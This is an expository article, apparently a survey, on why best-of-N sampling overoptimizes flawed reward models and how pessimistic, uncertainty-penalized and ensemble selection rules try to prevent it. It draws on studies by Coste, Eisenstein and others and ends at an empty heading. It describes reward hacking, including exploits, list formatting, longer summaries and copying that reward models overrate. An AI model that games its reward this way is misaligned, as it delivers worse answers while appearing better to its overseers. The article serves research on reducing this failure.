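# Pessimistic and uncertainty-penalized selection among sampled responses

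## Why can choosing the highest-scored of many answers make the result worse?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program sends one prompt to the model N times, a second model scores each answer, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The model that writes the answers is called the base policy, π_ref, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The scoring model is called the reward model, r̂. The program chooses using only the reward model's score, which stands in for the true reward r*, the real quality of an answer. The true reward might be whether a proof is valid or whether a person would find a reply helpful.

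If r̂ and r* agreed everywhere, more samples could never hurt, since the best of a larger pool is at least as good as the best of a smaller one. But real reward models make mistakes, and a large enough pool may well contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. The returned answer's score then keeps rising with N while its true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. Pessimistic selection rules are designed to keep the benefit of many samples without this fall. Some penalize answers with uncertain scores, and others limit how far the choice can differ from what the base policy usually produces.

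### Where the scores come from

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the usual recipe. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

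P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. More important for selection, the score does not indicate how much evidence supports it. An answer that resembles thousands of training examples and one that resembles none are scored on the same scale.

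A comparison also doesn't record why the annotator chose one answer over the other. In an example Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that recent sources are worth checking. The annotator prefers the longer reply, perhaps because the name is right or perhaps because the reply is fuller and more careful, but the training signal is the same either way. In ordinary answers, correctness and thoroughness probably occur together often enough that confusing them does little harm. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) attribute the problem to atypical answers, which can earn high scores through formatting and other surface patterns unrelated to correctness.

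### A worked example

Suppose a base policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Seventy percent are ordinary, with a true reward and a score of 0.5. Another 29% are good, with a true reward and a score of 0.8. The last 1% are exploits, with a true reward of 0 but a score of 1. This reward model is decent by the usual standard, since it correctly ranks about 95% of randomly drawn pairs of answers that differ in quality.

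Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the pool contains one. Otherwise, it returns a good answer if there is at least one, and an ordinary answer if all N are ordinary. The expected true reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.99^N − 0.3 × 0.7^N.

| N | Chance that the pool contains an exploit | Expected score of the returned answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.592 | 0.582 |
| 7 | 6.8% | 0.789 | 0.721 |
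| 50 | 39.5% | 0.879 | 0.484 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.005 |

The gain comes early because by N = 7 only 8% of pools consist entirely of ordinary answers, which leaves little for further samples to improve. The risk from exploits builds more slowly but keeps growing with N. The true reward peaks at N = 7, and from N = 32 onwards best-of-N does worse than returning a single answer at random, but the score column shows neither the peak nor the decline.

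Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and raised N as high as 60,000. As N grew, the large model's score for the selected answers first rose and then fell. They attributed the fall mainly to answers outside the smaller models' training distribution.

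Accuracy follows the same curve. Yu and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with the OASST reward model. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

### Why the rare answers decide the outcome

The exploits in the example make up the top 1% of the score ranking, and best-of-N returns answers from that part more often as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact weights. If the base policy's answers to a prompt are ranked by score, and u is an answer's position from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then best-of-N returns answers at position u with density N·u^(N−1). This density is flat at N = 1, and by N = 64 about half of its weight lies in the top 1%.

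Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at position u in the reward model's ranking. The expected true reward of best-of-N is the average of Q, weighted by how likely best-of-N is to select an answer at each position. Gui and colleagues prove that this average can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere. They also show that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their best-of-N results differ by at most Nδ times the range of possible rewards. A flaw confined to the top 1% can therefore shift the result at N = 5 by no more than 5% of that range, but it can dominate the result once N is in the hundreds. Benchmarks that report average preference accuracy can easily miss such a flaw because they average over the whole ranking.

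Only some kinds of error make Q turn down. Gui and colleagues analyze the case in which the score equals a bounded true reward plus independent noise. With Gaussian noise, best-of-N keeps improving towards the best attainable reward. With Laplace noise, whose extremes are more common, it plateaus. With still heavier tails, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and the result falls back to the base policy's average. It does not fall below that average, because the noise affects good and bad answers equally. Best-of-N does worse than a random draw only when the errors are larger among the bad answers, as in the worked example, and then even Gaussian noise is enough to cause it.

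There is some evidence that real reward models have this defect. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, using six recent reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of incorrect answers often had the larger spread. If both sets of scores are Gaussian, the averages govern the outcome at small N and the spreads govern it at large N. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

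N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers. The estimate is rough, and it is extremely sensitive to its inputs. With a gap of 1 between the means, a difference in spread of 0.4 puts the crossing near N = 23, and a difference of 0.25 puts it near 3,000. It is hard to see how anyone could set a safe N by intuition.

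It is less clear how often the fall occurs in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming benchmark, MBPP+. Of those six reward models, one gave its best results at N = 2, and three gave worse results with every sample after the first. These findings are reassuring for mathematics and general knowledge at small N, but a pool of 32 answers is too small to reveal a flaw confined to the top 1% of answers, and the large losses that Yu and colleagues found came at N = 512 with small reward models.

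The amount of training data also affects how many samples are worth drawing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained much smaller ones on its preferences. The achievable gain over the base policy grew roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the base policy's. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1 when N is large. Raising N therefore helps up to a limit that grows with M, and beyond that limit extra samples mostly add risk.

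### Measuring drift, error and loss

In an invited talk, *When Best-of-N is Worse*, Block names three things that determine how well best-of-N performs: the base policy's coverage, the quality of the reward model and the measure of success. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines each one for a fixed prompt x.

The density ratio, π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), is how many times likelier a selection rule π is to return answer y than the base policy is to produce it. For best-of-N, this ratio is at most N, and it can come close to N for the top-scoring answers. In the worked example with N = 50, the base policy produces exploits 1% of the time and the selection rule returns them 39.5% of the time, so their density ratio is 39.5. The ratio for good answers is only about 2.1.

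Coverage describes how much the base policy has to offer. Let π* be a comparison policy, some better way of answering that the selection rule hopes to match. The coverage coefficient is the average density ratio of π*, taken over the answers that π* itself gives:

C = E over y from π* of [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

If π* is the base policy, C equals 1. If π* often produces answers that the base policy almost never produces, C is large, and no selection rule can match π* without many draws. If π* returns only good answers, in the same relative proportions as the base policy, C = 1/0.29, or about 3.45, which in this case is also the average number of draws needed to find a good answer.

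The quality of the reward model enters as its mean squared error on answers drawn from the base policy:

ε_RM² = E over y from π_ref of [ (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² ].

Only the exploits contribute error in the example, so ε_RM² = 0.01 × (1 − 0)² = 0.01. The answers that best-of-N returns at N = 50 have a mean squared error of 0.395. The two figures differ because replacing plain sampling with selection multiplies the weight of each error by the density ratio.

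ε_RM² is a crude measure all the same. A reward model that overrated every answer by exactly 0.1 would also have ε_RM² = 0.01, and it would never change a single choice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter notion of error might exist and that their bounds may be conservative as a result. They keep this one because it is the standard choice in the theory and because developers can reduce it by fitting r̂ to the base policy's own answers.

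Regret is the comparison policy's expected true reward minus the selection rule's. Against the policy that returns only good answers, whose true reward is 0.8, best-of-N has a regret of 0.218 at N = 1, 0.079 at N = 7, 0.316 at N = 50 and 0.795 at N = 500.

### Pessimism, and where to apply it

The obvious remedy is to draw fewer samples. Gui and colleagues chose a cap on N using half of their data and tested it on the other half. In the six combinations with a bad top eighth, the cap raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32. But setting the cap required answers whose correctness was already known, and the right cap may differ from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues point to a deeper difficulty, which is that best-of-N needs a large N to find good answers but has no protection against overrated ones except a small N.

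Pessimism is an idea from offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn how to act from a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without trying anything new. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use a set of actions with noisy rewards to illustrate the danger of choosing the action with the highest estimated reward. An average over 100 trials is fairly reliable, but an action tried once may look excellent by luck. Although each estimate is unbiased on its own, the highest one tends to be too high, and it often belongs to an action with very little data. Best-of-N has much the same problem, with candidate answers in place of actions and preference data in place of the record.

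One remedy is to subtract from each estimate a penalty Γ that grows with its uncertainty, and then choose the highest result. Programs that can still experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, because trying an uncertain action will soon correct its estimate. A program that has only a fixed record can't try the action, so it can't correct the estimate this way.

For a single choice among answers, the guarantee takes a few lines. Suppose that Γ(y) is at least as large as the error |r̂(y) − r*(y)| for every answer y. Then r̂(y) − Γ(y) never exceeds the true reward. Let ŷ be the answer with the highest penalized score and y° any other candidate, such as the best one in the pool. It follows that

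r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y°) − Γ(y°) ≥ r*(y°) − 2Γ(y°).

The loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the good answer. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about the bad answers, no matter how many are in the pool or how high their raw scores are. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for decisions made over many steps.

The weak point is the assumption that Γ is at least as large as the error on every answer, including strange answers for which nobody has data. In the worked example, a fully valid penalty would have to reach 1 on the exploits, but changing the choice only requires the penalty on exploits to exceed the penalty on good answers by more than 0.2. An equal penalty on every answer would not change the choice, so the method depends on finding a measure of uncertainty that is higher for exploits than for good answers.

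Yu and colleagues distinguish two places to apply pessimism, one of which is the score of each answer. The rule then returns the answer with the highest r̂(x, y) − λ·α(x, y), where α estimates the uncertainty about that answer and λ sets how heavily it counts. For example, α can be computed from the disagreement among several reward models. If α singles out the exploits, the true reward in the example approaches 0.8 as N grows without limit. Otherwise, the rule fails just as best-of-N does.

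Pessimism can also be applied to the distribution of returned answers. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared rule does this by penalizing large density ratios, which keeps any rare kind of answer from dominating the output without needing to detect exploits. A crude version that caps the density ratio at 3 and otherwise maximizes the score would return exploits 3% of the time, good answers 87% and ordinary ones 10%. Its expected true reward is 0.746, which is higher than best-of-N can reach at any N, and drawing more samples does not reduce it. But the rule still returns some exploits, and it returns ordinary answers even when good ones are in the pool. Yu and colleagues similarly object that distribution-level pessimism suppresses all unusual answers to the same degree, including those that are unusual because they are better.

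## Does scoring answers by several reward models, and trusting the lowest score, help?

To penalize uncertain scores, a selection rule needs a way to measure uncertainty. The usual way is to train several reward models for the same task, called a reward model ensemble, and see how much their scores differ. The models should agree on answers that resemble the training data, because the data largely determine those scores. They may disagree on other answers, whose scores depend more on chance differences in training, such as the random values each model started from.

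### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose k reward models give answer y to prompt x the scores r̂₁(x, y), …, r̂ₖ(x, y). A selection rule combines each candidate's scores into one number and returns the candidate with the highest number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the mean minus the standard deviation.

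- Mean: μ(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ r̂ᵢ(x, y)
- Minimum, or worst case: minᵢ r̂ᵢ(x, y)
- Mean minus variance: μ(x, y) − λ·v(x, y), where v(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ(x, y) − μ(x, y))²
- Mean minus standard deviation: μ(x, y) − √v(x, y)

Suppose again that the base policy sometimes produces exploits, which have a true reward of 0. Three reward models score an exploit at 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6, and all three correctly score a good answer at 0.8.

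| Rule | Exploit | Good answer | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.867 | 0.8 | Exploit |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | 0.849 | 0.8 | Exploit |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.678 | 0.8 | Good |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.8 | Good |

The variance penalty fails here because the variance is only 0.036, so λ would have to exceed 1.875 to change the choice. This is mainly due to the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times larger, each model would rank the answers exactly as before, but the variance would be a hundred times larger. With the same λ of 0.5, the exploit's penalized score would be 6.9, against 8 for the good answer. A λ that works for one set of reward models may therefore have almost no effect with another.

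The standard deviation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, uses the mean minus β standard deviations as its lower bound on the reward. It computes the variance by dividing by k − 1 instead of k, which makes the penalty somewhat larger in small ensembles.

The minimum has no setting to tune, which Coste and colleagues regard as a major advantage, but they warn that it can be too cautious. Suppose the good answer scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 because one of the three models underrates it. The minimum is 0.4 and the mean minus standard deviation is 0.478, so both rules would instead return an ordinary answer that all three models score at 0.5. The plain mean is 0.667, so it would still return the good answer.

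### What averaging can and can't do

Coste and colleagues point out that the mean is not a conservative rule, because a single faulty model can still determine which answer is selected. If one of k models overestimates a score by E, the mean rises by E/k, and E has no upper limit. For example, if two of three models correctly score an exploit at 0, it will still beat a good answer with a mean score of 0.8 if the third model scores it above 2.4.

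The minimum overrates an answer only if every model does. Let ŷ be the answer that it returns and y° any other candidate. If at least one model does not overrate ŷ, then

r*(ŷ) ≥ minᵢ r̂ᵢ(ŷ) ≥ minᵢ r̂ᵢ(y°).

The loss relative to y° is then at most the amount by which the lowest score underestimates y°'s true reward. The argument is the same as for a penalty Γ that covers the error, with the lowest score in place of r̂ − Γ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the exploit's lowest score, 0.6, is far above its true reward of 0, but selecting by the lowest score still gives the right answer because 0.6 is less than 0.8.

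Averaging does help a great deal against small, independent errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze best-of-N with the mean of several scores. If the models' errors are independent, each with variance σ², the error of the mean has variance σ²/k. If the errors also have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected gap in true reward between the best candidate in the pool and the one returned is at most

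2·√(2σ² log N / k).

Using four models instead of one halves this bound. The bound for four models at N = 10,000 is the same as for a single model at N = 10, since log 10,000 is four times log 10.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for a policy that maximizes the ensemble's average score while paying a penalty for moving away from the base policy. As the number of reward models, k, grows, the policy's true reward approaches what optimizing the true reward function would achieve, at a rate of 1/√k. This holds only if the models' errors average to zero across training runs, so adding models does not remove errors they all share. The constant in the bound can also grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, so the bound may be uninformative under strong optimization.

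Adding models helps in a different way with exploits, which are rare, large errors. Suppose that exploits make up 1% of the base policy's answers, and that the original reward model scores each of them at 1 when the correct score is 0. Each added model has an independent 50% chance of making the same error on any given exploit, and otherwise scores it correctly. The lowest score is then too high only for exploits that every model overrates, which make up 0.25% of the base policy's answers with three models and 0.0625% with five.

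| N | Expected true reward, one model | Minimum of three | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.721 | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| 50 | 0.484 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| 500 | 0.005 | 0.229 | 0.585 |

Each added model halves the share of dangerous exploits, so they still do the same damage eventually, but at roughly twice the N. Averaging three models would do almost as well here, because one correct score of 0 lowers an exploit's mean to at most 0.667, below the score of a good answer. The minimum has a clear advantage only when one model scores the exploit somewhat lower than the others do, as with the scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6.

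### Models with different zero points

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, which is harmless when the model is used alone but can make an ensemble fail. Eisenstein and colleagues note that each model can have its own offset, a constant C(x) that is added to all its scores for prompt x and can differ between prompts.

Adding a constant to one model's scores doesn't change how the mean ranks the candidates, because every candidate's mean shifts by the same amount, but it can change how the minimum ranks them. Suppose the third model in the example scores everything one point higher. The exploit's scores become 1.0, 1.0 and 1.6, and the good answer's become 0.8, 0.8 and 1.8. The minimum now selects the exploit, by 1.0 to 0.8, because the third model's scores are never the lowest, so its lower score for the exploit no longer affects the result.

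The mean minus standard deviation does even worse. It gives the exploit 0.917 and the good answer 0.662, although the models' scores for the good answer differ only because the models have different zero points, or offsets. These offsets also make the variance unreliable. Part of the variance comes from the offsets alone and is the same for every candidate, but another part depends on how the offsets correlate with real differences between the models' scores. The penalty is therefore larger for answers favoured by models that happen to have high offsets.

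Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training by penalizing the sum of the two scores in each comparison. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, each reward model minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + η·(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²,

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and η is a small positive number. Adding C to both scores does not affect the first term, but it changes the sum by 2C. Training therefore favours the offset that brings the sum close to zero, and models that learn from the same comparisons end up with roughly the same zero point. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the sums away from zero. *RewardUQ* has it in a loss to be minimized, where the plus sign is correct.

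Best-of-N also allows a simpler fix, which is to subtract each model's average score over the N candidates for a prompt from its individual scores. This cancels any offset for that prompt. Afrin and Shihab point out that putting each model on a common scale across all prompts is not enough, because it leaves the offsets for individual prompts in place.

Offsets also complicate the evidence that reward models disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for a correct, unremarkable answer about who created Superman varied widely. Some of that variation may reflect real uncertainty, but ten models could give one answer very different scores and still rank answers the same way.

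### Testing the rules on up to 12,500 samples

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, in this case one with 7 billion parameters from the AlpacaFarm project. The base policy, with 1.4 billion parameters, generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. The team then trained smaller reward models on these labels, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Because human annotators often disagree, they also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

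Each ensemble contained five reward models of the same size, trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. For best-of-N, the team drew up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Picking the best of 12,500 corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 8.4 nats from the base policy. Generating and scoring the answers took about 700 GPU hours.

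With clean labels, all three ensemble rules improved the final gold score of the 44-million-parameter models by about 30% over the average single model. With noisy labels, the improvement was about 75%, although the abstract gives 70%. Under noise, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimization as N grew, but selecting by the minimum or with a variance penalty (λ = 0.5) did not at any N tested. Four models did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little, and most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. When the same scores were used to train the policy by reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small penalty on drift to eliminate it.

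The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero, so win rates give a clearer picture. At N = 12,500 with noisy labels, the gold model scored the minimum's answers higher than a single model's 58.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the variance penalty and 57.8% for the mean, each with a standard deviation of about one point. The variance penalty had a larger lead over the mean with the smallest reward models, 61.3% to 57.7%, and with the largest, 73.8% to 72.3%. On this measure, most of the benefit came from using five models rather than from the rule for combining their scores. But win rates count a disastrous answer as one loss, so they could miss the rare, severe failures that conservative rules are meant to prevent.

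The best argument for an ensemble in this study may be that a good single reward model was hard to identify. The model with the highest validation loss, meaning the worst fit to held-out comparisons, did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. A developer who chose one model by validation loss, the usual check, could easily have chosen one that overoptimized.

Answers with high gold scores could also be inaccurate. When a prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, selecting by the minimum score returned an answer that put Seattle–Tacoma 10.7 miles away, while the variance penalty returned one that put it 23.7 miles away. Both answers name a sensible airport, but at least one distance must be wrong.

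### Does caution add much to averaging?

Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly on grade-school math problems, where correctness is easy to check, using five reward models and N = 32. On 120 test problems, the mean selected a correct answer 12 times, the minimum and an uncertainty-penalized score 13 times each, and the best single model nine times. The one-problem difference between the mean and the two cautious rules is no evidence that caution helps. The advantage of five models over the average single model was clearer, at 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

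This was a weak test of pessimism because the base policy solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, and a pool of 32 answers will rarely contain the kind of exploit that appears once in a thousand samples. Still, its result matches that of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the choice of rule usually made little difference and that the minimum was the weakest overall.

Longer optimization does expose the limits of averaging. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on math problems, rewarding it with the average verdict of four language models on its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with extended training the average verdict kept rising while accuracy fell.

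Developers have also used conservative scores in training, but this has produced little evidence about the penalty. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking items, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean score. Its comparison with a single reward model tests the whole scoring pipeline, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of averaging. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead gives more weight to judges that are confident in their ratings and masks out cases where judges disagree.

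*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for using the minimum. Its method, PEPO, has no separate reward model. Instead, it splits the preference data into L disjoint parts and trains a copy of the language model on each. Each copy scores an answer by how much more likely it is to produce that answer than the original model was. PEPO corrects these scores for per-prompt offsets and takes the lowest. To produce an answer, it draws a candidate from a proposal model, such as one of the copies, and accepts it with a probability that depends on the copy that scores it lowest. PEPO therefore rarely accepts an answer that only one copy scores highly.

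The lowest of several scores is unlikely to overrate an answer if each model independently has some fixed chance of underrating it, because the chance that none of them does so shrinks geometrically with the number of models, L. Barla and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of |X| prompts and |A| possible answers, L = (7/2)·log(|X||A|²/δ) models are enough for a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this guarantee, the loss relative to a comparison policy depends on how well the data cover that policy's answers, and poor coverage of other answers does not matter.

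A 95% guarantee would need 43 reward models even for one prompt with 100 possible answers. In the experiments, two or three were enough to stop performance from falling during training, and on two of the language models a larger ensemble made the results worse. Each of the L reward models learns from only 1/L of the data, so adding models makes each one's scores less accurate. Coste and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by training every reward model on all the data, but this made their models less independent.

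Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that ensemble penalties also affect answers the reward models can judge well. The reward models disagree somewhat even on familiar answers, so a rule that subtracts this disagreement from the score may pass over the best of them. Their alternative, applied during training, penalizes only answers containing words that the preference data do not support in that context.

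A more practical objection is the amount of computation, since five reward models and N = 500 mean 2,500 scores for every prompt. *RewardUQ* describes several designs that need less computation because the members share one pretrained language model and differ only in a small scoring layer or a set of added weights. In its tests, the size of the shared model and its starting point mattered most, and models already tuned to predict rewards made better starting points than generic ones. However, sharing most of the network also makes the members more likely to make the same mistakes.

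## What happens when all the reward models make the same mistake?

An ensemble protects against an exploit only if at least one reward model gives it a low enough score. Suppose three reward models score an exploit at 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, although its true reward is 0, and all three correctly score a good answer at 0.8.

| Rule | Exploit | Good answer | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.8 | Exploit |
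| Mean minus variance, λ = 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.8 | Exploit |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.909 | 0.8 | Exploit |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 | Exploit |

Every rule picks the exploit, so the ensemble does no better than a single model. Its expected true reward is 0.721 at N = 7 and 0.005 at N = 500, as before. A heavier penalty helps little. The rule would have to subtract about 3.7 standard deviations to change the choice, and that works only because all the models give the good answer the same score. If they scored it at 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75, both answers would have the same standard deviation, and no multiplier would change the choice.

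How often reward models make the same mistake depends on where their errors come from. Randomness in training produces errors that differ between models, while flaws in the preference data or the pretraining text can affect every model that learns from them.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Reward models can fit the same comparisons and predict held-out ones equally well, but give very different scores to answers unlike any in the data. Researchers call this underspecification, because the data don't determine which of these models training will produce. It matters for selection because best-of-N tends to return unusual answers.

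Eisenstein and colleagues designed an experiment to separate variation due to pretraining, when a language model learns from general text, from variation due to fine-tuning, the shorter stage that turns it into a reward model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting values and the sample of text they learned from. The team then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

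Two of the tasks used human preference data. In TL;DR, the base policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness it continues a conversation as an assistant. A third task used labels for individual examples instead of comparisons to score whether a news summary was consistent with its article. For best-of-N, the team sampled up to 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies per prompt.

The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but often ranked different answers highest. At the largest size, the 25 models averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Given the same 16 summaries, two of the largest models ranked the same one highest 40% of the time if their pretraining differed and 57% of the time if they shared it. For assistant replies, the figures were 44% and 55%. Two random choices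 would match 6% of the time.

Two reward models may choose different summaries from the same 16 because the best two are equally good, so the scores that other models give to the chosen summary are more informative. A single random summary scored 0.67 on average. At N = 64, the selected summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that selected them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. The apparent gain over a random summary was therefore about 24% smaller when models with different pretraining did the scoring, but only 11% smaller when models with the same pretraining did. This suggests that models with the same pretraining share many of their errors.

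The gap between the selecting model's scores and those of differently pretrained models also widened as the pool grew, from 0.15 at N = 2 to 0.53 at N = 64. The other models' scores for the selected summaries still rose at every step up to N = 64. By this measure, larger pools improved the summaries, but by less than the selecting model's scores indicated.

### Pretrain and fine-tune ensembles

The next question was whether more varied reward models make a better ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues compared fine-tune ensembles, whose five members share one pretraining, with pretrain ensembles, whose five members each have their own. They also tried the median, the middle of the five scores, as a fourth rule. A larger T5 reward model judged the results, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which it scored the selected answer above one from the base policy. These are the results for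 the 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward models | Rule | Summaries, N = 64 | Assistant replies, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | None | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | Median | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
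| Pretrain ensemble | Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble | Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varied pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule for summaries, where even the worst pretrain ensemble beat the best fine-tune ensemble. Its advantage was smaller for assistant replies, where a fine-tune ensemble using the mean beat pretrain ensembles using the other rules.

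The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only for summaries with smaller reward models. With the smallest models, the mean minus standard deviation won 73.1% of the time and the mean won 72.1%. The minimum generally did worse, probably because exploits are rare enough that a pool of 64 responses seldom contains one, so the rule has little to protect against. It also ignores four of the five scores for every ordinary answer, which makes its ranking noisier.

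The judge in these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might share their errors. The team therefore repeated the test for the largest reward models with PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that was not trained on that data. Single models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than the other ensembles for summaries, but the ensembles did not differ significantly for assistant replies. The team did not have people judge the selected answers.

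### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found clear shared errors when they used the scores to train the policy by reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-64 can. In the Helpfulness preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, so the annotators showed no clear preference for lists. After training, lists made up roughly 50% of the policy's replies with three of the five reward models, and also with the ensemble of all five.

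The other tasks had similar problems. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the post, although the annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. When the team trained for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims can contain fewer errors. Pretrain ensembles did not prevent any of this, because all their members rewarded the same features.

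These results come from reinforcement learning, not best-of-N. The study did not report how often best-of-N selected lists or how long its selected summaries were. But the same thing could happen under selection. If a base policy wrote 8% of its replies as lists and every reward model ranked lists above all other replies, best-of-8 would return a list 49% of the time. Best-of-N can't return a summary longer than the longest one sampled, however, whereas reinforcement learning can keep training the policy to write longer ones.

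The reward models in an ensemble can give similar scores to answers very unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

For example, suppose annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and three reward models learned to add 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011 points for each extra word. For a summary 200 words longer than usual, they would add 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points. The standard deviation of these bonuses grows with length, but their mean grows about 12 times as fast. Both the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation therefore keep rising with length, however bad the summaries become. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest looking for uncertainty measures that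 account for distance from the training data.

### Comparison with the more hopeful result

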